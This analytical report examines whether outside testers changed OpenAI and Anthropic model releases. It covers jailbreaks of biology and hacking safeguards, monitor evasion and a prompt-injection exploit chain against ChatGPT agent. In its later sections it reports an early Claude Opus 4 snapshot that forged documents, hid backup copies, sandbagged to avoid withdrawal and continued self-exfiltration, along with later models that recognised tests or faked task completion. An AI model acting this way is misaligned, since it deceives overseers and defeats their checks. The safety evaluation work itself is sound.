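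Other changes came from different sources. The user trial guided OpenAI's attempt to make pictures of people more diverse, and concerns among artists led it to make the system refuse to imitate living ones. For the security-camera trick, the card lists no specific fix, only plans for monitoring that would flag photorealistic images. It does include one small fix alongside the red teamers' tests of whether DALL·E 3 could forge official documents. According to the caption of a fake Missouri birth certificate, the current system refuses the prompt, though OpenAI doesn't state whose work led to the refusal.

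### GPT-4o, August 2024

The testing of GPT-4o was much larger. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 external red teamers took part, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages between them. They tested the model at several stages of development, in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

In the first phase, 10 people tested early versions that accepted text and audio, one exchange at a time. In the second, 30 people held longer conversations with versions that had the first safeguards and also accepted images. In the third, 65 people tested improved safeguards to help OpenAI improve them further. In the fourth, 65 people used the final candidates in the iPhone app and compared their performance. The four groups add up to 170, so some people presumably took part more than once.

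OpenAI released GPT-4o's text version in May, in the middle of this campaign, but delayed the new voice mode, the main subject of the testing. METR and Apollo Research examined the model only after the text release, so their findings could support the decision to release it but could not have influenced that decision. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks independently, and Apollo thought the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

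The card contains better before-and-after figures than its predecessors.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o-early | GPT-4o-deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a person by voice | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Answers when identification is allowed, as with a famous quotation | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handles questions about a speaker's traits correctly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The share of tests in which the model wrongly identified a speaker fell from 17% to 2%, and the share of questions about speakers' traits that it mishandled fell from 40% to 16%. The model should refuse to guess how intelligent a speaker is, for example, but give a cautious answer about an accent. (OpenAI's text gives the gains on voice identification as 14 and 12 points, while its table implies 15 and 13, probably because of rounding.) OpenAI attributes these improvements to post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour.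 It doesn't give the number of test questions, or say how much of the post-training drew on red teamers' material.

OpenAI's main statement of credit is that red-team data "motivated the creation of several quantitative evaluations". This doesn't establish whether the red teaming made the model safer. A tester might notice that the model guesses at speakers' intelligence, and OpenAI might then write several hundred questions that invite such guesses, train the model to refuse them and measure the improvement. In that case, the tester's finding would have led to a safer model. But OpenAI could also have planned the training already and used the red-team data only to measure its effect.

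OpenAI says it sometimes used insights from red teaming to generate synthetic data, but does not say whether the data went into training or testing. It also reused red-team material to check whether mitigations worked across different voices.

The GPT-4o system card has a table of mitigations for six risks: imitating voices, identifying speakers, reproducing copyrighted material, inferring personal traits, producing disallowed content, and producing erotic or violent speech. None of the six entries mentions a red teamer. Several mitigations reused existing safeguards, such as running the usual text classifier on a transcript of the conversation. Others were new. For example, the version of the model given to the first voice users was instructed not to sing at all.

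GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI writes that "we" observed this during testing, which could mean its staff, the red teamers or both. It added a classifier that ends the conversation if the model's voice departs from the approved ones, and in internal tests the classifier caught every meaningful departure. OpenAI already knew the subject was important, since it says the risks of voice imitation were very similar to those it had identified in Voice Engine, its earlier speech generator.

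OpenAI reports few fixes for the specific problems it attributes to red teamers. Testers got the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud, and worried that an emotional voice would make such claims more persuasive. They also found that it could speak a foreign language with a non-native accent. Internal and external testing produced anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the safeguards. OpenAI lists all of these as risks for which mitigations were "nascent or still in development". It did study persuasion in detail and found that the voice model was no more persuasive than a human speaker, which addresses part of the testers' concern but did not involve changing the model.

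The card doesn't name a red-team finding for any of the risks with measured improvements, and it rarely reports an improvement for the findings it attributes to red teamers.

### Putting the six questions to the strongest credits

The table lists the best candidate from each card. For GPT-4o, that is the training on questions about personal traits, because it showed a measured improvement and plausibly drew on an evaluation that red teamers inspired.

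| Question | GPT-4: prompts for refusal training | GPT-4V: ungrounded inferences | DALL·E 3: public figures | GPT-4o: personal traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found before release? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, for voice |
| Change reported? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tied to the finding? | Only to red-team prompts in bulk | Yes, to red-team data on this risk | Partly, along with user data | Not directly |
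| Fix retested? | No separate result | Yes, by OpenAI | Yes, by OpenAI | Yes, by OpenAI |
| Tester confirms, in the card? | No | No | No | No |
| Already known to OpenAI? | Unclear | Unclear | User data showed it too | Yes, from GPT-4V |

The GPT-4V card has the strongest evidence that red teaming changed a model, but even there the change probably had several causes. Comparing an early version with the launch version measures the effect of all the safety work done in between, whoever suggested it. To isolate the effect of the red-team data, OpenAI would have had to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without, and compare how often each refused. None of the four cards reports such an experiment.

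The GPT-4o campaign came nearest to an independent retest, because 65 outsiders tried the final candidate models. They were well placed to judge whether the problems from earlier phases were gone. OpenAI doesn't publish what they concluded about individual fixes, and the scores it reports come from its own evaluations.

It is also easier to tell who first knew about the risks for GPT-4o. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4V to refuse to guess people's traits from photographs, so someone there had probably thought of doing the same for voices. The PDF of the system card supports this, since it describes identifying the potential risks of speech models first, and then expert red teamers discovering "additional novel risks." The web version, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, omits the first step and begins the passage with the red teamers. Its readers could easily credit outsiders with finding risks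 that OpenAI had listed before the red teamers arrived.

### What OpenAI wanted from red teaming

OpenAI's description of its method helps explain why its system cards so often credit red teamers only with contributing to evaluations. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists several benefits of red teaming: finding new risks, probing for gaps in existing mitigations, enriching safety metrics, helping create new measurements, and strengthening public trust in risk assessments. Repairing the model is a separate job that neither this list nor the definition of red teaming in OpenAI's *Response to NIST executive order on AI* includes.

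OpenAI's companion post, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, describes the main decisions in a red-teaming campaign: what to test, whom to invite, which versions of the model to give them, and what form their final reports should take. It also explains that outside testing helps OpenAI build evaluations it can reuse and improve.

There is a good case for turning testers' findings into evaluations. A tester's conversation shows that one version of a model failed once, but an evaluation based on it lets OpenAI look for the same failure in every later version. A patch for that one conversation might do less good. Using evaluations does make the testers' influence harder to trace, because by the time a score improves, their original complaint can no longer be picked out from the rest of the dataset. The final reports could link the complaint to the score, but the cards contain only summaries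 and selected examples of what testers found.

OpenAI later began to publish scores from tests built on red teamers' conversations. *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers GPT-4o's image generator. After the manual testing, OpenAI turned thousands of the red teamers' adversarial conversations into an automated test of its safeguards. It measured how often the system avoided forbidden output and how often it accepted permissible requests. This is a more direct check than most in the 2023 cards, because it tests the safeguards against attacks that outsiders devised. However, OpenAI still ran the retest itself, and an overall score doesn't show which attack led to which repair.

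The credit has since become more specific. The ChatGPT agent card of 2025 gives the number of submissions testers made, and the GPT-5.6 card of 2026 credits vulnerabilities to AISI by name. AISI publishes some of its findings, so readers can at least look for a second account of those vulnerabilities.

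## Safeguards patched after government testers broke them

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing accounts of the British and American institutes' attacks on their models' safeguards, including the kinds of weakness the testers found and what the companies did about them. The companies leave out how the attacks worked, since publishing a method could help other attackers, and they vary in how much they reveal about the fixes.

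### From attack to patch

An attacker usually has to beat several safeguards. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and act on websites for its user. OpenAI had trained the underlying model to refuse dangerous biology requests. In case that failed, a fast classifier flagged conversations about biology for a slower monitor, a second AI model that checked whether an answer was too dangerous to show. A universal jailbreak has to beat all these automatic layers. OpenAI also reviewed suspicious accounts and banned users who sought help with biological threats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the fast classifier caught 96% of biology content in tests, and that the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set.

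Testers who find such an attack send the developer the conversations in which it worked. The developer repeats the attack and works out which layer missed it. It may then retrain a classifier, close a gap in the product or change the rules a monitor applies, and run the attack again. The testers then attack the repaired system, ideally with new variations, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI also collects jailbreaks that got past one version of its monitor and uses them to test the next.

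A capability score gives the developer less to act on than a working attack does. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had a contractor recruit people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They took quizzes on how to make two dangerous biological agents, using ordinary search tools for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. On one subject, average scores were 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, they were 37.8% and 36.9%. OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent had no large effect, and the data support this but don't rule out a small one. An engineer could not tell from these averages which answers to block or which classifier to retrain.

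### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the product as having reached its "High" capability threshold. The release therefore depended on the safeguards that the testers attacked.

OpenAI gave both institutes early access to prototypes and a set of biological queries to try. AISI could also read OpenAI's policy and the monitor's private reasoning, which made weak points easier to find. It first tested an older model, o3, with an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reports that it patched all seven.

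OpenAI did not publish the number of attacks found in each round, which would have made the total more informative. A falling count would suggest that the patches were working, and a rising count that AISI was learning faster than OpenAI could repair. OpenAI wrote at launch that it would share the updated system with AISI for further testing, so AISI had apparently not yet tested the final version.

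In a separate campaign, 16 members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety, submitted 110 sets of conversations they considered unsafe and 69 they considered safe but worth a second look. In 25 of those 69, the system had refused a harmless request. Only 16 of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's thresholds, and OpenAI has not said how many of those, if any, it patched and how many it judged allowed.

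At most about one in seven of the submissions that the experts considered unsafe met OpenAI's threshold. The experts may still have been right about the others, because each submission came with a checklist of specific content that would help someone build a weapon, and an answer can be unwise without containing much of it. OpenAI also used difficult prompts from the campaign to test the model without its monitors. The release candidate answered safely 87.9% of the time, which left the other 12.1% for the monitors to catch. o4-mini, an older model that OpenAI did not rate as High capability in biology, answered safely 77.9% of the time.

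FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the same safeguards. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each getting past some layers but not all. It also warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so the whole defence could fail if that monitoring did. FAR.AI still thought ChatGPT agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI reports no fix for the three vulnerabilities and no change in response to the warning. Leaving the vulnerabilities unfixed may have been reasonable, since other layers still held, but OpenAI doesn't give a reason.

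### The longer collaboration on GPT-5

Two months after the launch, OpenAI described AISI's work in more detail. AISI began attacking the biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued after ChatGPT agent's release in July, until GPT-5's release in August. The two teams met about once a week. By the end, AISI had filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which probably include some or all of the seven universal attacks.

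OpenAI gives two examples of what it changed. In the first, AISI had found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, some by hand and some with automated tools. OpenAI used them both to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement, so the measurement can't show how well the monitors would handle new attacks.

In the other example, AISI found gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material enter or leave without any moderation check, and OpenAI made a range of changes to close them. Testing the classifiers alone would not have exposed these gaps, because the material never reached the classifiers.

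OpenAI also reports AISI's view that the complete system became substantially stronger. Late in the testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. AISI could still break the system, but OpenAI had turned off account bans for it. An ordinary attacker who tried the same thing would probably be banned before succeeding.

There is some evidence that the bans would work. Before ChatGPT agent's launch, OpenAI sent two days of red teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every red teamer active on those days entered the queue for high-risk accounts, and staff banned them all. The exercise was short, and OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts it involved or whether anyone tried to spread an attack across several accounts, as a determined attacker might.

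AISI's brief statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, refers readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts and confirms that both companies gave the institute in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details. This makes it unlikely that the companies invented the collaboration or badly misdescribed it. But the statement doesn't discuss individual attacks or fixes, so it doesn't show whether a particular patch worked.

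### CAISI's attack on the released agent

Attackers could also take control of ChatGPT agent by hiding instructions in a web page, if the agent read and followed them. Several security firms tested for this before launch, but OpenAI did not publish their attacks or its fixes, to avoid giving future attackers a guide.

OpenAI did publish its own scores. In tests where the attack required the agent to fetch private data before leaking it, the model resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for a version of Operator, an earlier product that also used a web browser. OpenAI added monitors, requests for the user's confirmation and limits on network access, which could stop an attack even if the model failed to resist it.

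CAISI showed that an attack could get through several layers of security in ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI, CAISI's team found two conventional software vulnerabilities but at first thought them useless because of other security measures. The team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. The team reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

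These flaws are among the most serious that any developer has credited to a government tester, and their repair was among the fastest. But by then CAISI was attacking the public product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July and dates the collaboration to that month, so the flaws may have been exploitable for up to two weeks.

CAISI's access before launch gave its team an initial understanding of how the system worked. Without that understanding, CAISI might have found the flaws later or missed them, so the early access probably led to a quicker repair after launch.

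OpenAI's fix probably left the agent as easy to hijack as before. CAISI's attack required both hijacking the agent and exploiting software flaws, so correcting the flaws would be enough to stop it. The fix also took only one day, and teaching a model to resist hijacking usually takes longer than correcting software. OpenAI doesn't say what it changed or how often the attack worked afterwards.

### The government tests of Anthropic's classifiers

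Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, covers tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the programs it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes attacked several versions of them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied models with protection ranging from none to the full set, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one defence at a time. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to success.

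Anthropic describes five general kinds of weakness and its response to each.

| What the testers found | What Anthropic reported doing |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection that misled the classifiers | Patched the vulnerabilities |
| A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges | Restructured the safeguards |
| Harmful requests hidden by encoding | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks that used obfuscation tailored to Anthropic's defences | Improved its filters |
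| A universal jailbreak refined by an automated system | Was using it to improve the safeguards |

The restructuring is the most significant change. Anthropic decided that the jailbreak had exposed a weakness in how the safeguards fitted together, which other attacks could exploit too. It therefore redesigned the system to deal with the whole class of attacks, rather than only teaching its classifiers to recognise that one. If the redesign works, attackers will have to find a new kind of weakness, whereas getting past a narrow patch takes only a new disguise for the same attack, which they may find in an afternoon.

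Anthropic says the finding prompted the redesign, so the causal link is as clear as any in the public record. But testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, and Anthropic doesn't say when they found this one. If testers found it after Claude Opus 4 was released, the redesign better protected a model already in public use and perhaps helped prepare the next one, but it didn't change that launch.

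Anthropic also doesn't say which institute found which weakness, or whether either institute retried the jailbreak on the redesigned system. Both probably could have, because Anthropic kept giving them its latest safeguards. But Anthropic reports no result, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the redesign made the system to attack.

### Models released in 2026

By 2026, government testers had expanded their focus from biology to include hacking. OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious hacking queries to try on GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a jailbreak AISI developed in six hours worked on all of them, including in long tasks with tools. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

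OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak it had verified from other outside red teamers' campaigns against the same safeguards. It is less definite about AISI's jailbreak and does not say that the launch version blocked it.

Penligent, a security vendor that summarised the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks and didn't seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the attacks reported before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

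These attacks were the kind that OpenAI most wanted to prevent. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step will be slow and get worse results. A jailbreak that lasts through a long task removes that obstacle. Testers also found another one in every round, which gives little reason to think the patches were preventing such jailbreaks in general, however well each patch stopped the attack it targeted.

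OpenAI added a new safeguard to the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family. Classifiers monitor patterns inside the model as it writes and pause the answer for a check if harmful content seems to be coming. This looks like the broader kind of repair needed after AISI's results. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the company's better coverage of universal jailbreaks to jailbreaks found by its own automated red teaming. AISI may have contributed to the new design, but OpenAI doesn't link the design to AISI's work.

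OpenAI could help outsiders judge the remaining risk by publishing how many jailbreaks both it and AISI found. Biologists use a similar overlap to estimate animal populations. In an invented example, if OpenAI had found 10 universal jailbreaks and AISI 7, with 5 on both lists, OpenAI would have caught five-sevenths of AISI's. If it had caught the same share of all the jailbreaks that existed, there would be 14 in total. The two lists would contain 12 different ones, leaving 2 undiscovered. With only 1 in common, the estimate would be 70, with 54 undiscovered. The method would tend to give too low a total, because both teams would find the easy jailbreaks and miss the same hard ones. It would still give readers an idea of whether the testers had found most of the problems or only a few.

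Transformer counted the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that the company credited to AISI, but the count doesn't show how many Anthropic repaired. AISI's blog doesn't show this either. As of late October 2026, the blog listed no post specifically about the safeguards of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, though it did list one on the simulated supply-chain attacks that Astra carried out without being asked.

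OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names no government tester in its account of safeguard testing. It reports that four private organisations attacked the safeguards and that none found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which required an attack to unlock enough forbidden behaviour without making the model much worse at the task. It doesn't report how many lesser jailbreaks they found. Over the same period, OpenAI's own staff, who had the advantage of being able to read the model's reasoning, found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations for them. Some of these jailbreaks may not have met the criteria either, but they show that the safeguards still had weaknesses to fix despite the private testers' clean result.

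OpenAI also tried old jailbreaks on Astra, and none of the hacking attacks from earlier reports produced a qualifying exploit on its benchmark. Those attacks probably included AISI's on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If so, this was a useful retest, though OpenAI ran it late and alone. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap is less impressive than it looks, because AI attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models and OpenAI expected those models to do badly. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes the result more credible.

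After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refused more than 90% (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9%, but it also answered fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol, 95.3% compared with 99%. OpenAI may have acted on the earlier result, but it doesn't say so. It had its own reasons to strengthen Astra's refusals, because its internal tests had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less safe on biology than GPT-5.5.

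### Six questions for each case

The table covers the main findings, as the developers reported them. The answers for GPT-5.6 Sol rely on Penligent's summary.

| Finding | Found before release? | Change reported? | Tied to the finding? | Fix retested? | Tester's view, as the developer reports it | Developer already knew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's seven attacks, ChatGPT agent | Yes | Yes, all patched | Yes | Partly, during the four rounds | None on individual patches | Not stated |
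| AISI's reports, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | At least some | Yes, for some | Yes, for some | Yes, in repeated rounds | Safeguards much stronger | Not stated |
| CAISI's exploit, ChatGPT agent | No | Yes | Yes | Not reported | None on the fix | Probably not, since OpenAI calls the flaws novel |
| The jailbreak behind Anthropic's redesign | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Not reported | None on the redesign | Not stated |
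| AISI's jailbreak, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes, several updates | Implied | Not successfully by AISI | Could not verify the final version | Not stated |
| AISI's jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes | Yes | By OpenAI | Expected similar attacks | Overlap unknown |
| Four private firms, GPT-6 Astra | No qualifying jailbreak | None tied to their work | – | – | Only OpenAI's summary | – |

The developers are much clearer about which findings led to changes than OpenAI was in its 2023 and 2024 system cards. The weak point is now testers' final check of the version that the public will get, because a patch made in the last days before a release leaves little time for testing unless the developer delays the release.

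### Whether safeguards now take longer to break

AISI has also measured safeguards across many models. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. MLex (2025) put the increase at 40 times in two years, which would take a 10-minute search to just under seven hours.

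AISI had nevertheless found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection still differed from company to company. A user who wants dangerous help can choose the least protected model, so better safeguards at one company do less good if a competitor's equally capable model is easy to break.

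A fortyfold increase in expert hours is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but the hours also depend on how skilled the testers are, which grows with every model they test, and on how much the developer shows them. If AISI's testers were more experienced and better informed in 2025 than in 2023, the increase understates how much the safeguards improved. But the time to a first jailbreak doesn't show how long a second would take, or how quickly an attacker could reuse a method someone else had published.

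The trend also can't show how much of the improvement came from AISI. Developers were already building stronger safeguards because their own policies required them for more capable models. A better test would compare safeguards before and after AISI's attacks, both at developers that let AISI attack their prototypes and at developers that did not. This test would still be imperfect, because the companies that invite the most scrutiny may also invest the most in safety.

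The 2026 results don't show the increase continuing. AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, and some of its jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol also took only hours. These attacks targeted safeguards against hacking, which have to stop attackers without blocking defenders who ask for similar help. Biological safeguards may be easier to make strict, so the figures for the two fields aren't directly comparable. But if the time needed had kept growing fortyfold every two years, a model from spring 2026 would have taken AISI well over a day of expert work.

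Attackers have better tools too. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A program like this can search for days unattended, so once testers rely on them, jailbreaks may take fewer expert hours even as safeguards improve. AISI would then also have to count computing time to tell whether a model had become harder to break.

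## Models retrained after outside testers found deceptive behaviour

When testers report that a model lies to the people it works for, the developer has to train it further, because engineers can't find the part that produces deception and replace it. Repairing a filter, by contrast, doesn't require changing the model. Further training creates a new snapshot, which may also behave differently in ways nobody wanted, and the testers' finding describes the previous version.

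Checking whether the retraining worked requires running the tests again, which sometimes only the testers can do. Apollo Research did not give Anthropic the full details of its tests of Claude Opus 4, according to a risk report completed in October (Anthropic, 2025). Testers have good reason to withhold such details, because a developer could use them to train the model to pass.

### Apollo's test of an early Claude Opus 4

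Before releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception, in case its own staff had missed something. Apollo looked for in-context scheming, in which a model learns that its developers don't share its goal and deceives them to pursue it.

The goal usually comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that open an interaction. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes two main versions of each test. In one, the prompt tells the model to achieve its goal and says that nothing else matters, while in the other it only states the goal. One task also has a version with no goal, which shows what the model does without encouragement.

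In the most extreme transcript, the early snapshot was defending an animal-welfare policy at a fictional farming company. It wrote a "legally binding" commitment to the policy with invented signatures from regulators and shareholders, drafted a press release, hid backup copies of the model, and wrote scripts to restore the policy after it was gone. The plan would probably have failed even inside the test, because the model had misconfigured one of its scripts.

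According to Apollo's summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, including OpenAI's o1. It sometimes stuck to a lie under questioning. It also sandbagged, meaning it scored badly on purpose, when it found out that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. It was less able than two earlier Claude models to sabotage other AI systems, and Apollo did not think its scheming could cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot "either internally or externally".

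Fortune (2025) and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the advice within two days of the launch. Both said it concerned an early version of the model.

### The further training

Anthropic wrote in the system card that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed them largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot obeying harmful system prompts far too readily. It also noted that most of Apollo's prompts asked the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that none resembled an ordinary assistant's prompt. But it called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous frontier model, "highly concerning".

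The fault also appeared outside Apollo's scenarios. When Anthropic's staff told an early snapshot that it was a shopping assistant for the dark web, it tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, the staff discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, and they restored it. They did not think the omission was the only cause, and they considered the problem largely solved only after several kinds of intervention over multiple rounds of training.

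Anthropic's own tests support that. In one, the system prompt described a medical-advice app that ran on the model and sold sham products. Early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the final model complied much less often, at the same rate as earlier Claude models.

The training was less effective against some related behaviour. If the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present at launch. The company accepted the risk because it trusted its security and because the model rarely began such an attempt. Developers may therefore release a model with a behavioural problem that their own staff have found.

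Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, it believed the model now behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models".

### Apollo's retest after the launch

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again for the final model after Apollo had advised it not to deploy. The same commenter praised the system card overall and thought other companies did far worse.

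The criticism seems right to me about the evidence, because Anthropic relied on a substitute for a test that Apollo could have repeated. Retesting also matters because a snapshot that obeys almost any instruction gives testers so many obvious failures to report that they may never reach the subtle ones. The best counterargument is that Apollo had seen no catastrophic risk, so launching without its final approval was not reckless.

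Four weeks after the launch, Apollo Research published a comparison of the two versions, using its results on the early snapshot with Anthropic's permission. It pooled every run from seven tasks. When the prompt only stated a goal, or gave none, the released model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot. The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a stricter standard than ordinary statistical significance. When the prompt insisted that nothing but the goal mattered, the overall change was not significant, with the released model doing better on four tasks and worse on three.

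Even the halved rate was higher than any Sonnet model's. Anthropic's "roughly in line" claim therefore doesn't hold in these tests when the comparison is with its own models, though it may hold for competitors' models.

The results also fit poorly with Anthropic's explanation. If the early snapshot schemed mainly because it obeyed system prompts too readily, fixing that should have helped most with the most forceful prompts. Apollo found the opposite. The explanation may still be right, because Anthropic trained the model to resist harmful prompts, and a typical goal in Apollo's tests, such as promoting renewable energy, is harmless. The model could have learned to refuse harmful requests and still go to extremes for a harmless goal.

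Apollo also came to doubt its advice, which it called a "soft recommendation", and was unsure whether it had been too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or which safeguards the released model would have. In hindsight, it would have told Anthropic to investigate the source of the scheming and do more safety training before deploying the model. Anthropic did do more safety training, and it found a cause for at least part of the problem.

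### Whether the advice changed the release

| Question | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| Found before release? | Yes, in an early snapshot |
| Change reported? | Yes, several rounds of further training |
| Tied to the finding? | Only loosely: Anthropic links both to the same fault |
| Fix retested? | By Anthropic before launch, by Apollo afterwards |
| Tester confirms it? | In part |
| Developer already knew? | Largely, according to Anthropic |

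The sequence of events is one reason to think Apollo changed the release. Apollo objected to a snapshot, Anthropic trained the model further, and the released version schemed less in Apollo's tests. According to Anthropic's risk report, its alignment evaluations influenced how much harmlessness training the model received and how strongly that training emphasised system prompts. The report includes Apollo's work among the materials for those evaluations. Managers also find it hard to ignore an outside organisation's written advice not to deploy, especially if they expect to publish it.

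But Anthropic says its staff had already seen most of what Apollo found. It describes finding the missing dataset during its own investigation, without mentioning Apollo. It also doesn't say that the early snapshot was ever a candidate for release, so the advice against releasing it may not have changed any plans. The advice against internal use could have mattered more. Anthropic reviewed internal and external pilot use of the model before launch, but it doesn't say which snapshots people were using or whether anyone stopped.

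The timing is inconclusive. The fictional documents in Apollo's most extreme transcript are dated 29 April 2025, and a transcript from the released model contains files from late May. Apollo gave its scenarios believable dates, so it probably tested the early snapshot about three weeks before launch. That left time for more training, but not much time to diagnose a new problem.

On this evidence, Apollo more likely confirmed work already under way than started it, though it may have persuaded Anthropic to do more. This would be much easier to judge if it were known when Anthropic's staff first recorded the excessive obedience and when they found the missing dataset. If both came before Apollo's report, it would matter what Anthropic added to its training plan afterwards. New training to reduce deception in pursuit of harmless goals would suggest Apollo's influence, since that was its particular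 complaint.

### Later models and the tests they recognise

A low deception score after retraining is weak evidence of honesty if the model can recognise tests. Recognising a test can also raise the score, if the model treats the scenario as fiction and plays along.

Awareness of being tested was a small problem with Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research found that models said they were in a test, and acted on it, in fewer than 1% of runs, so stated awareness can't explain the halved scheming rate. Apollo did have to fix its scenarios, because models noticed implausible dates and files too small to contain a real model. Anthropic flagged 5 of its 414 audit transcripts for the final Opus 4, compared with 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.

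In one experiment, Anthropic told models to insert a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, at least once in 5,000 attempts, but never when an auditor was checking. The audited attempts were easy to spot because they came with questions that looked like test material. Without reasoning in writing first, Opus 4 succeeded in 75.3% of trials and Sonnet 3.7 in 6.3%. The models were following instructions, but a model with bad intentions would also need to recognise when it was being audited.

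By the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, models' recognition that they were being tested had become a main finding. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessments of models from several developers.

| Model | Date listed | What Apollo reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Deception in some scenarios; regular reasoning about the purpose of tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Sandbagging and strong test recognition |
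| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Sometimes falsified data or pretended to finish tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Near-perfect scores when tested on its ability to sabotage AI research |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Low rates of covert deception, similar to its predecessors |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | May 2026 | The highest rate of test recognition Apollo had seen |
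| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | No evidence of substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming |

The list doesn't link any of these findings to a change in a model. Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests most clearly affected Anthropic's confidence in its evidence. Anthropic called the behaviour a warning sign that models might soon be able to subvert its assessments, and said that its risk report on Opus 4 did not cover Sonnet 4.5.

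Apollo stopped testing Opus 4.6 without reaching a formal conclusion. The model's output described the situation as a test so often that Apollo did not think it could reach one in the time available. Anthropic released the model anyway. In Anthropic's own experiments, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common when researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, which suggests that Apollo was right to worry.

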